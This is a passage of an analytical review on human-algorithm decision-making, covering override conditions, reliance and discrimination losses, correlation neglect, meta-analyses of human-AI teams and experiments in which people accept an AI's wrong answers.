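Suppose, for example, that there are 20 nonstandard yes-or-no facts about a patient, and a doctor learns at most two of them. She could learn any of 211 combinations, but at least 18 facts stay unknown, so she must average over at least 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible patients. If their severities are independent draws with a standard deviation of 1, their average typically differs from the overall mean by about 1/512. Even the best of the 211 combinations would, on average, move her estimate by less than 0.01.

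Under a second theorem, a patient who benefits from an accurate assessment should prefer the algorithm once there are enough facts. Someone whose payoff is concave in the evaluation, such as a risk-averse job applicant whose wage equals the evaluation, should prefer the human. An evaluator who knows less gives estimates that vary less, which suits someone who dislikes risk.

Iakovlev and Liang calculate that if the human sees 10 per cent of the facts and the algorithm 90 per cent, only 14 facts are enough to favour the algorithm, provided the payoff is not too close to a straight line. This is less surprising in whole facts, because the human sees one fact chosen for the patient while the algorithm sees 12 fixed ones. In the version with independent draws and no standard facts, the algorithm then has to average over four possible patients and the human over 8,192.

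That version also shows how much the result depends on the assumption of ignorance. In it, every fact can change the meaning of every other fact in ways nobody could guess, so an evaluator learns almost nothing until she has nearly the whole list. Medicine is rarely like that. Doctors know that smoking harms the lungs whatever else is true of the patient, so learning that a patient smokes is informative by itself.

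Iakovlev and Liang are clear about this limit and describe several cases in which the result fails:

- **The direction of the effects is known.** In one example every "yes" is good news about the person. Somebody whose answers are all "yes" can raise the evaluation from 0.25 to 0.275 by revealing a tenth of them, and the gain does not shrink as the list grows.
- **Few facts matter.** If a job candidate is convinced that only ten nonstandard facts bear on ability, and an interview has room for all ten, context can be worth a great deal.
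- **A particular fact has a known effect.** A patient under assessment for thyroid disease who lived near Chernobyl in 1986 knows that this raises the risk. Telling the evaluator can matter a lot, although the patient should still expect little from the remaining facts, whose effects he does not know.

The broken leg is the same kind of case as Chernobyl. Everybody knows that a broken leg is likely to keep someone from going to the cinema, so the theorem gives no reason to ignore it. The theorem does undermine the more general complaint that a formula cannot include everything about a person and that some unnamed fact it omits might change the answer. A patient who can name the missing fact and say which way it should shift the prediction has a much stronger case for a human evaluator than one who feels only that he is unusual.

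The model also leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice. It assumes that both evaluators draw the correct statistical conclusion from what they see, which rules out an algorithm that predicts the wrong quantity or faces changed conditions, and a human who is biased or inconsistent. It also doesn't cover information that only the human is allowed to see, for instance because of privacy rules. The theorem therefore supports using a formula with many inputs only after somebody has checked that it predicts the right quantity for the people it now assesses.

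### When the system can hear the context

Meehl's formula had no input for a broken leg. A user can tell a general language model about one, and the model has almost certainly learned from its training text what people can't do with a broken leg. Iakovlev and Liang acknowledge that such models blur their distinction between fixed and tailored inputs. They suggest reading the theorem as a comparison between two kinds of machine, and conclude that a patient who wants accuracy should prefer an algorithm trained on many facts to a conversation that gives ChatGPT fewer.

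This follows if the conversation is short and the patient has no idea which facts matter. But a current model can often read the patient's full record and also discuss it, so it can have both the many inputs and the tailored ones. Its user may also know that a particular fact is important. The difference between human and machine then depends on which of them receives the deciding fact and responds to it correctly, rather than on whether their inputs are fixed.

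In the break-even formula, conversation raises b, the system's accuracy in exceptional cases. Suppose users mention the deciding fact in half of these cases, and the system is then as accurate as in ordinary ones. With the earlier numbers, b rises from 0.4 to 0.65, and the break-even share of exceptional cases rises from 20 to 40 per cent. If errors in exceptional cases count five times as much, the share rises from 4.8 to about 12 per cent. If b reaches the person's accuracy of 0.8, the system is ahead however common the exceptions are. These gains depend on users supplying the right facts, which they may not recognise as relevant.

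Letting a model take in extra facts also makes its accuracy harder to measure, which the formula does not show. Because Sarbin's equation was fixed, he could measure its accuracy on a new group of students. A model that changes its answer in response to whatever people tell it does not follow one fixed procedure, and a test without those additions does not measure how well it uses them. An irrelevant remark might change its answer as readily as news of a broken leg. To estimate b for such a system, testers have to give it cases that include the unusual fact, and some with a striking fact that should make no difference.

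### Wrong beliefs and cases that look alike

So far the choice has been between the system and the person for every case. The better of those two policies is what Guo and colleagues call the rational baseline, R∅. The gap between it and R, the ideal decision-maker's expected payoff,

Δ = R − R∅,

is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. When Δ is small, a person who works with the system can add little even by using it perfectly.

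Guo and colleagues divide a person's loss into two parts and measure each as a fraction of Δ. Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too rarely, which can result from a mistaken belief about how good it is. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions because the person can't tell which cases call for it.

Suppose a system and a person disagree about 100 decisions, each with two options, so exactly one of them is right each time. The system is right in 56 of 80 ordinary cases and 4 of 20 exceptional ones. Always following the system gives 60 correct decisions, which is the baseline. An ideal decision-maker who can recognise the exceptional cases, but has no other information about who is right, follows the system in the ordinary cases and the person in the exceptional ones, and gets 56 + 16 = 72 right. Δ is therefore 72 − 60 = 12 decisions.

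Anna thinks the system is equally good everywhere and follows it in all 100 cases. She gets 60 right, and her loss of 12 is entirely reliance loss, since nobody who follows the system every time could do better. Ben correctly believes that the system fails in a special kind of case that makes up about a fifth of the total, but he cannot recognise these cases. He follows it 80 times, as often as the ideal decision-maker, but the 20 cases in which he rejects it are all typical ordinary ones. He gets 52 right, made up of 6 of the cases he decides himself, 42 of the other ordinary cases and 4 of the exceptional ones. His loss of 20 is entirely discrimination loss, and he would have got more cases right by following the system every time, as Anna did.

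Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments and found both kinds of loss, in different proportions. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine with help from a system that was consistently better at it than they were. Δ was small, and almost every group would have done better by always following the system. In most of Meehl's studies, too, the person knew more than the system but had little to add.

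In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered questions from a law school admission test with help from a system about as accurate as they were. Together they beat the baseline but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. The researchers had suspected over-reliance, and participants did follow the system more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. But nearly all of their loss was discrimination loss, which comes from failing to distinguish when to follow the system from when not to, so telling them to trust it less would hardly have helped.

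The size of that loss is uncertain, because almost every question in such an experiment is unique. In Guo and colleagues' main calculation, the ideal decision-maker learns from the experiment's own answers, and so does better than anyone could without seeing them first. They repeated the analysis with a more cautious benchmark, grouping similar cases together, and report that their conclusions held.

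The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the system's recommendation immediately, and others made their own prediction first. Those who predicted first followed the system at a rate closer to the ideal, but their discrimination loss was slightly higher. Predicting first seems to have corrected how much they relied on the system without helping them recognise when it was wrong.

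## Whether a person who knows more should overrule the system

A doctor who uses the pneumonia model can follow most of its scores and overrule it when she has information it lacks. Whether this beats following the model every time depends on how many exceptions she catches and how often she mistakes an ordinary patient for one.

### The override condition

Suppose a person takes over a share d of the exceptional cases and, by mistake, a share f of the ordinary ones. In these cases she sets the recommendation aside and decides for herself, even if she sometimes reaches the same answer. In all other cases she follows the system. In the symbols of the break-even formula, where q is the share of exceptional cases, her overrides change the overall accuracy by

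qd(h₂ − b) − (1 − q)f(a − h₁).

The first term is her gain on the exceptions she catches, and the second is her loss on ordinary cases that the system would have decided better. Overriding therefore helps only when

d/f > (1 − q)(a − h₁) / (q(h₂ − b)).

In the earlier example the system was right in 90 per cent of ordinary cases and 40 per cent of exceptional ones, and the person in 80 per cent of both. If 5 per cent of cases are exceptional, the threshold is 0.095 / 0.02 = 4.75, so she must be nearly five times as likely to override in an exceptional case as in an ordinary one. For 1,000 cases, the expected errors are:

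| d | f | Exceptional cases taken over | Ordinary cases taken over | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 116.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 25 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 124.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 25 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 134 |

Someone who catches half the exceptions but also overrides the system in a tenth of the ordinary cases reduces errors by 0.5 per 1,000 decisions. If she overrides it in a fifth of the ordinary cases, never overriding it would lead to fewer errors.

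Equivalently, overriding helps if more than 20 per cent of the cases she takes over are exceptional, which is the earlier break-even share applied to those cases alone. It can therefore help even if nearly four in five of her overrides are false alarms. This form of the condition is easier to check, because a hospital could estimate that share by reviewing a sample of the cases its doctors decided for themselves.

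If an error in an exceptional case is five times as harmful as one in an ordinary case, the threshold falls from 4.75 to 0.95. Even a person who overrode at random, with d equal to f, would then do slightly more good than harm.

This assumes that, within each class, her overrides are unrelated to whether the system is right, but in practice they may well be related. A doctor may notice further signs of illness in an ordinary patient and override the model just where it is wrong, so that her overrides of ordinary cases do less harm than the formula implies. But if she overrides whenever a score surprises her, she may be rejecting scores that reflect a real pattern she has missed.

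The formula also treats h₂ as an average over all exceptional cases. If she overrides only when she has learned the deciding fact, and is then always right, each override gains 0.6 instead of 0.4 and the threshold drops to about 3.2. Overriding only for a specific fact that the system lacks should also keep f low, because a general feeling that a patient is unusual can arise with any patient.

### Screeners, advisers and radiologists

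In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. For each child in a report, a tool estimates the risk of another report and the risk of removal from the home, and it shows the worker the highest score. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the report out. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when the tool showed scores for 92.5 per cent of reports, and some of those scores were wrong.

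The fault was that the tool miscalculated inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare. The workers could open the correct records, which helped them make better-informed decisions, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

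In terms of the override condition, the workers' d was higher than their f. This does not show that d/f exceeded the threshold, which may be well above 1, or that the children were better off. The workers also had an easier task than a doctor who has to think of asking about an unusual exposure, because the correct facts were in records they already used.

College advisers usually have to find the missing facts by talking to students. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined a trial at Georgia State University that combined software alerts about at-risk students with intensive advising. The trial assigned 520 students to a small group of specially trained advisers and 517 to ordinary ones. After four years the first group's grade average was 0.16 points higher, and after six years its graduation rate was 7 per cent higher.

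Those results concern the whole programme, so they do not separate the advisers' judgment from the software. To examine that judgment separately, Schechtman and colleagues used logs of 5,269 meetings, in which advisers recorded which of 20 listed interventions they had made, such as sending a student to career counselling. The test compares students who look the same on everything an algorithm could have seen. If those who received an intervention later had different results from those who did not, the adviser may have been responding to something outside the data.

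Five kinds of intervention passed the test, and Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two in three of the interventions advisers made were plausibly "expertly targeted". The advisers' written comments mention money troubles, personal circumstances and career goals, which are mostly missing from administrative records. Passing the test is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it, because students who received an effective intervention would also have done better if advisers had assigned it by coin toss. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone cannot establish whether the advisers used expertise. The programme also ran at 11 institutions, and only Georgia State showed significant benefits.

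In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2023) varied the information that professional radiologists had when assessing cases. Contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of what they already knew. The researchers conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help.

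People can give an AI system too little weight for two reasons, which need different remedies. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring said that the more than 225 radiologists under-responded to the AI almost entirely because they acted as if it were less accurate than it is. In a separate experiment, fact-checkers did so mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Better evidence about the AI's accuracy might help the radiologists, but the fact-checkers needed to learn how accurate they were themselves.

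For fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy automates the cases in which the AI is confident and passes the uncertain ones to people along with its prediction, although showing them the prediction added a negligible benefit. This policy depends on the AI being less confident when it lacks an important fact. The pneumonia model would not have been less confident about patients with asthma, because the records gave it consistent evidence that they survived.

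### Giving every recommendation the same weight

Somebody who has private information in only some cases should treat the recommendation differently in those cases. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong hypothesise that people tend not to. They expect people to average the two predictions,

final prediction = w × algorithm's prediction + (1 − w) × own prediction,

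and to use roughly the same w whether or not they know anything the algorithm doesn't. They call this naive advice weighting. Their experiments found that people relied too much on the algorithm when their own insight was valuable and too little when it was not, which increased their errors.

A shop manager might have an algorithm that forecasts sales of 100 umbrellas in each of two weeks. In the first week she has no special knowledge and guesses 140, and the shop sells 100. In the second she knows that an outdoor festival is coming and guesses 160, and the shop sells 160. If she goes halfway between her guess and the algorithm's forecast each time, she predicts 120 and 130 and misses by 20 and 30. Giving the algorithm more weight would improve the first forecast and worsen the second, and giving it less would do the opposite. She would do better to start from the algorithm's 100 each week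 and add only the extra sales she expects from the festival.

This habit may explain why people with useful knowledge can fail to improve on a system. It is like having d equal to f, because the person overrules the system as readily in ordinary cases as in exceptional ones.

### The average result in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of the laboratory evidence. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23,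 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The better of the two alone is the same baseline that Guo and colleagues used, so on average the participants would have lost nothing by giving up case-by-case judgment. The average conceals large differences, however:

| Experiments | g against the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| People better alone | 0.46 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
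| Creating content such as text or images | 0.19 |

The figure for creating content is based on only 34 effect sizes and is not significantly different from zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task is significant. Neither explanations of the AI's output nor statements of its confidence had a significant effect.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the first two rows with a study that used the same procedure for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When classifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that if people are better at the task, they are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

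A calculation supports this reading. If the person's and the AI's errors are independent, and advice matters only when exactly one of them is right, participants picked the right one in about 86 per cent of such cases with birds but only 60 per cent with reviews. Always siding with the AI on the reviews would have been right in 69 per cent of those cases.

The pattern across all the experiments may have a simpler cause, though. People may have no skill at telling when the AI is right and always move partway towards its answer. They would then perform worse than a system that is better than they are, because they stay too close to their own view. They would still improve on what they would have done alone when working with a worse system, because its answers contain some useful evidence. The meta-analysis cannot separate this from Malone's explanation, because it compares average performance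 and does not track how people treated each recommendation.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) is an update that covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents found, read and coded the studies, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The studies hardly overlap with those in the 2024 review, so this is close to an independent replication of the pattern.

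The second figure is less certain than the first. Only 171 of the effect sizes, about 9 per cent, come from experiments that tested the AI alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest. Most of the underlying studies therefore show that a tool helps people, but not whether people using the tool do better than the tool alone. The pipeline can also misread papers, and the team checked only 30 by hand at each stage.

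People gained more from generative AI when it was stronger than they were, and also when it explained its answers. Combinations of people and AI did better against both baselines when they divided the work, for instance by taking separate subtasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory, since studies that divide the work may differ in other ways.

Neither meta-analysis directly addresses whether someone who knows more should overrule a system. In the hotel-review task, the person and the AI judged the same text, and nobody had a private fact comparable to a broken leg. Results like these caution against overriding a system because of a different reading of the same evidence, but they apply less to someone who has evidence the system lacks.

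### Whether people can learn when to override

The participants in these experiments also had little chance to learn when the system fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' decisions were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback.

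In those conditions the combination tended to do better, with g = 0.12 against the better of the two alone, compared with −0.17 without feedback. The difference was larger where the AI explained its answers:

| Conditions with explanations | Effect sizes | g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

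Explanations may help mainly when people can find out which ones go with right answers. The evidence for this is tentative, because the interval in the first row includes zero and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had trial-by-trial data, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI only when the task gave them informative signals.

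Learning to spot exceptional cases is likely to take much longer than learning how good a system is overall. If 5 per cent of cases are exceptional, a session of 30 trials contains one or two of them. In real work, feedback may also arrive late or not at all. A call worker who screens out a report may never hear what happened to the child, and a doctor who admits a patient with asthma does not learn how that patient would have done at home.

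### Counting the same evidence twice

A second judgment adds little unless it rests on different information from the first. Suppose one patient in 100 has a disease, and a doctor treats a patient only if the patient is more likely than not to have it. A finding from her examination multiplies the odds of disease by ten, which raises the probability from 1 to about 9 per cent. An AI then reports a positive result from a separate blood test, which multiplies the odds by ten again. The probability is now just over 50 per cent, so she treats the patient.

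If the AI had instead reached its conclusion by reading her examination notes, it would have added nothing, and the probability would still be 9 per cent. A doctor who missed this would multiply the odds by ten twice and treat a patient who probably does not have the disease. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the error of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence.

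Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, express the point with a measure of what information is worth. Let v(S) be the most that a signal S could reduce the expected loss from a decision. If H is what the person knows and A is the AI's output, the AI's marginal value to her is

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

With the separate blood test, neither signal could have changed the decision alone, so v(H) and v(A) are both zero, but the two signals together have value. With the copied notes, v(A | H) is zero no matter how accurate the notes are. The benefit she gets is v(A | H) minus whatever she loses by using the AI's output badly, so she would do better without the AI if that loss is larger than what it adds.

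Some of the same researchers developed this into a testable model, which the press reported in late 2026. In Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, the person and the AI each see some of a common pool of equally informative clues. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If she ignores the overlap entirely and gives the AI's evidence full weight, its advice makes her less accurate when λ is above one half and

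AI's clues / her clues < 2λ − 1.

Suppose a person has 25 clues and the AI has ten, nine of which she already has. At this overlap of 0.9, any AI with fewer than 20 clues would lower her accuracy. If she is right 76.0 per cent of the time alone, this AI lowers that to 75.2 per cent.

The harm is small because the AI so often reaches the same conclusion as the person using it. In this model, a person who gives the AI full weight and no more loses at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy this way. Her confidence is distorted more than her accuracy, because she mistakes repetition for confirmation. In Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), Bennouna, one of the researchers, compares the effect to an echo chamber.

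Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers gave an answer and a confidence level, saw the response of one of two language models from 2024, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 61.2 to 82.4 per cent. With the stronger model, GPT-4o, they reached 85.1 per cent, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4. With the weaker one, Llama-3.1-8b, they reached 79.5 per cent and Llama alone scored 78.7, a difference that was not statistically significant.

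The workers' main error was giving the AI's evidence too little weight, about 0.285 of what it deserved, rather than double-counting. At that level of trust, advice can harm a person only if the overlap λ exceeds about 0.86, even if that person ignores the overlap completely. The estimated overlaps were 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and the data also show that the workers did not ignore the overlap completely. The study therefore supports the model's account of undertrust much better than its account of echo chambers.

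Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that picks the likelier answer whenever worker and AI disagree, using only the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92 per cent of disagreements, while the workers chose it in 70 per cent, and following the rule would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, probably because they could read the AI's reasoning and sometimes see that it was bad. Inspecting a recommendation can therefore be more useful than knowing the system's record, at least when the system is weak.

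Overlap varied by subject, from about 0.20 in mathematics to almost nothing in moral reasoning, and it could be much higher in other kinds of work. A radiologist and an AI that examine the same X-ray share most of their evidence. So do a doctor and a chatbot when the chatbot's only information about the patient is the doctor's description. If that description leaves out the patient's asthma, the chatbot's agreement gives the doctor no reason to think that the asthma doesn't matter.

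### Following advice to avoid blame

A doctor may be sure that the system is wrong and follow it anyway, because a mistake made against its advice would be worse for her than one made by following it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this situation in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. They suggest that the difference can come from audits or public backlash, or from loss aversion if people measure losses relative to the recommended action.

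In a version of their model for the pneumonia decision, an unnecessary admission costs 1, and sending home a patient who then deteriorates costs 9. The doctor should admit anyone whose risk of deteriorating at home is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. Now suppose the system recommends sending the patient home, and the hospital's managers question unnecessary admissions that go against its advice. If this adds 1 to the doctor's cost for such a mistake, she admits only when the risk is above

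(1 + 1) / (1 + 9 + 1) ≈ 18 per cent.

A doctor who knows about the asthma and puts the risk at 15 per cent will send the patient home, although she believes admission would be better. The pressure can also favour admission. If the system recommends admission, and a bad outcome after she overrules it would add a penalty of 10 for her, her threshold for admitting falls to 1/(1 + 9 + 10), or 5 per cent. She will then admit a patient whose risk she puts at 7 per cent, even if she would rather keep the bed for someone else.

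Teaching her about the system's weaknesses would not fix this apparent over-reliance, since she already knows that the system is wrong. Either a justified override must have fewer downsides for her, or the system must give its advice differently. McLaughlin and Spiess consider withholding some recommendations. Their model is theoretical and does not measure how common such behaviour is, but they cite Albright's study of bail decisions, which found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks.

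The model assumes that the doctor otherwise uses her information perfectly, so any penalty for overriding can only make her decisions worse. The radiologists and the ChatBench workers gave the AI too little weight, and some pressure to follow it might have improved their accuracy. But a general penalty would also discourage the doctor who knows about the asthma. Requiring a short written reason for each override would probably do less damage, because she can name the fact that the AI lacks, unlike someone acting on a vague doubt.

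## How people respond when a system advises outside its domain

Someone who knows more than a system can correct it only if she notices when it is wrong. In most of the experiments described so far, the system was asked questions it was suited to answer, so participants had little reason to look for exceptions. Other experiments examine what people do when a system has no sound basis for its answer.

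### Questions the system could not answer

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. People rarely write about such details online, so a language model trained mostly on online text has little information about them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered these questions incorrectly.

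The five experiments had 3,132 participants, who each got six questions and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the questions, for instance by typing "I don't know" or leaving the box empty. People who could ask the AI declined only 6 per cent. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of their requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. People then declined 44 per cent of the questions without AI and 3 per cent with it.

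The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. In the experiment that reminded them of this before every question, the results per 100 questions were:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28 | 40 | 32 |
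| AI available, no payment | 11 | 87 | 2 |
| No AI, payment | 27 | 32 | 41 |
| AI available, payment | 16 | 76 | 8 |

The number of right answers fell from 28 to 11, which would not have happened if the AI had only led people to answer questions they would otherwise have declined. Some participants must have given up an answer that they knew or could have worked out.

Payment helped a little. Paid participants asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, gave more right answers, and declined more often. But on these figures, paid participants with access to AI lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions, while those without it lost an average of 3 cents. They would have lost nothing by declining every question. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would do less to make people decline when AI was available, but it increased declining by a similar amount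 in both groups.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, much as search engines now display unrequested summaries. Without payment, people declined 35 per cent of questions when they had no AI and 1 per cent when they had it. They got 27 per cent right without AI and 7 per cent with it. Unsolicited advice therefore had much the same effect as advice people had to request.

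One of the experiments asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants without AI gave an average rating of 30 and were right 28 per cent of the time. Those with AI gave an average of 76 and were right 10 per cent of the time.

These numbers do not measure how often AI misleads people, because Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that they expected the model to get wrong. They also put the questions to three stronger models in July 2026. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all got the vehicle question wrong but answered most of the others correctly. No one has yet tested whether advice that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

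Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, following it cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, but this means judging reliance by its outcome. The participants had no record of the model's performance and received no feedback, and many may have known that chatbots are usually good at film trivia. Given what they could know, some of them may have relied on the model appropriately. The experiments do show that people can do much worse with a system than without it when the system has a good general reputation but lacks the relevant facts.

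### Cognitive surrender

Few participants could have checked the film answers from memory. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles that people can check with some effort, adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In that test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants answered seven such puzzles, and most participants could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

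In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those with access to the chatbot opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using your own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem you are still thinking about.

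The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Someone who would have said 10 cents without help is not over-relying on a chatbot by accepting that answer from it. The change in accuracy is a better measure. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with access to it, including those who did not open it, solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong.

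If p is the share of puzzles that the chatbot gets right, access to it makes no difference to average accuracy when

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 45.8,

which gives p ≈ 0.36. If people behaved as they did here, even a chatbot that was wrong on three puzzles out of five would therefore slightly improve their average. They would probably stop following such a poor system if they could see its mistakes, but in this experiment they received no feedback. Their average confidence was 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent without the chatbot, and it did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers increased.

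A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. When they opened the chat, they followed 67 per cent of the right answers and 72 per cent of the wrong ones, which suggests that they hardly distinguished between the two. When participants without a time limit opened the chat, they followed 80 per cent of the right answers and 75 per cent of the wrong ones. The difference between the two groups in how selectively they followed advice was not statistically significant.

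A third experiment offered half of its 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right:

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, when chat opened | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice followed, when chat opened | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Puzzles solved without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
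| Puzzles solved when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Reward and feedback made people more selective, but improved their unaided performance even more, so the accuracy gap between solving a puzzle alone and solving it with a wrong answer available grew from about 12 to 19 percentage points. The size of this change is uncertain because the unaided figures come from only one puzzle per participant. Still, the chatbot lowered accuracy even among people who were trying hard and had just seen it make mistakes.

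### Experiments that change the domain

Participants in these studies had no sign of which answers would be wrong. In real work, a person may see that a case is unusual. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether this helps by giving people some cases like those a model had learned from and some that differed from them. For example, a model that had learned only from older defendants might have to assess younger ones. Participants predicted whether defendants would offend again, using two sets of criminal records, and guessed people's professions from short biographies.

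On familiar cases, people using the AI tended to do worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. The gap was smaller on shifted cases, and in the criminal records task people sometimes did slightly better than the AI. The gap may have narrowed partly because the AI was less accurate on shifted cases, which made it easier to match.

How often people agreed with the AI is more informative. With the criminal records, they agreed with it less often on shifted cases than on familiar ones, and in particular accepted fewer of its wrong predictions. With the biographies, they agreed with it more often on shifted cases.

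Chiang and Yin (2021) also found that people relied more on the AI in unfamiliar cases. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to participants' belief that they themselves performed worse on such cases. This may explain the mixed results. An unusual case can lower a person's confidence in both the system and herself, and her reliance depends on which falls further. She can therefore trust the system less and still have more reason to follow it. For example, she may normally expect to be right 70 per cent of the time and the system 80 per cent, but revise these to 50 and 70 for a strange case.

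Later research mostly found more reliance when decisions were harder. Zhang and colleagues had 200 people sort biographies into the same five professions that Liu and colleagues had used, with help from an AI that was right about 74 per cent of the time. They measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8,

where a is the share of people who chose the most popular of the five answers. The score is 0 if everybody agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. Participants accepted wrong predictions far more often as difficulty rose, though the AI also drew some of them into errors on the easiest biographies. A difficult case is not always an unfamiliar one, but both can leave people without an answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

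*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports an experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results. The researchers also designed a business case that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong, because solving it required combining spreadsheet figures with details from interviews. About 84 per cent of consultants without AI solved this case, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those with it.

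These consultants were doing their own kind of work and had all the documents they needed to find the right answer. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one may well solve this case, just as stronger models answered most of the film questions. The study is therefore weak evidence about which tasks AI fails at today, but better evidence that professionals can miss the point at which a system stops being useful, since the tasks it can and can't do may look equally difficult to them.

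### Why people accept the answer

A chatbot's wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones, and it often gives a single answer where a web search might turn up several that conflict. Marcoccia and colleagues think this removes a reason to pause. A chatbot's human-like manner might also encourage people to accept its answers, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave did not test this.

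Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The threshold may instead stay the same while people's confidence rises above it. The paid participants in the experiment with confidence ratings allow a rough comparison. They gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so they should have answered whenever they thought they had more than a 50 per cent chance of being right.

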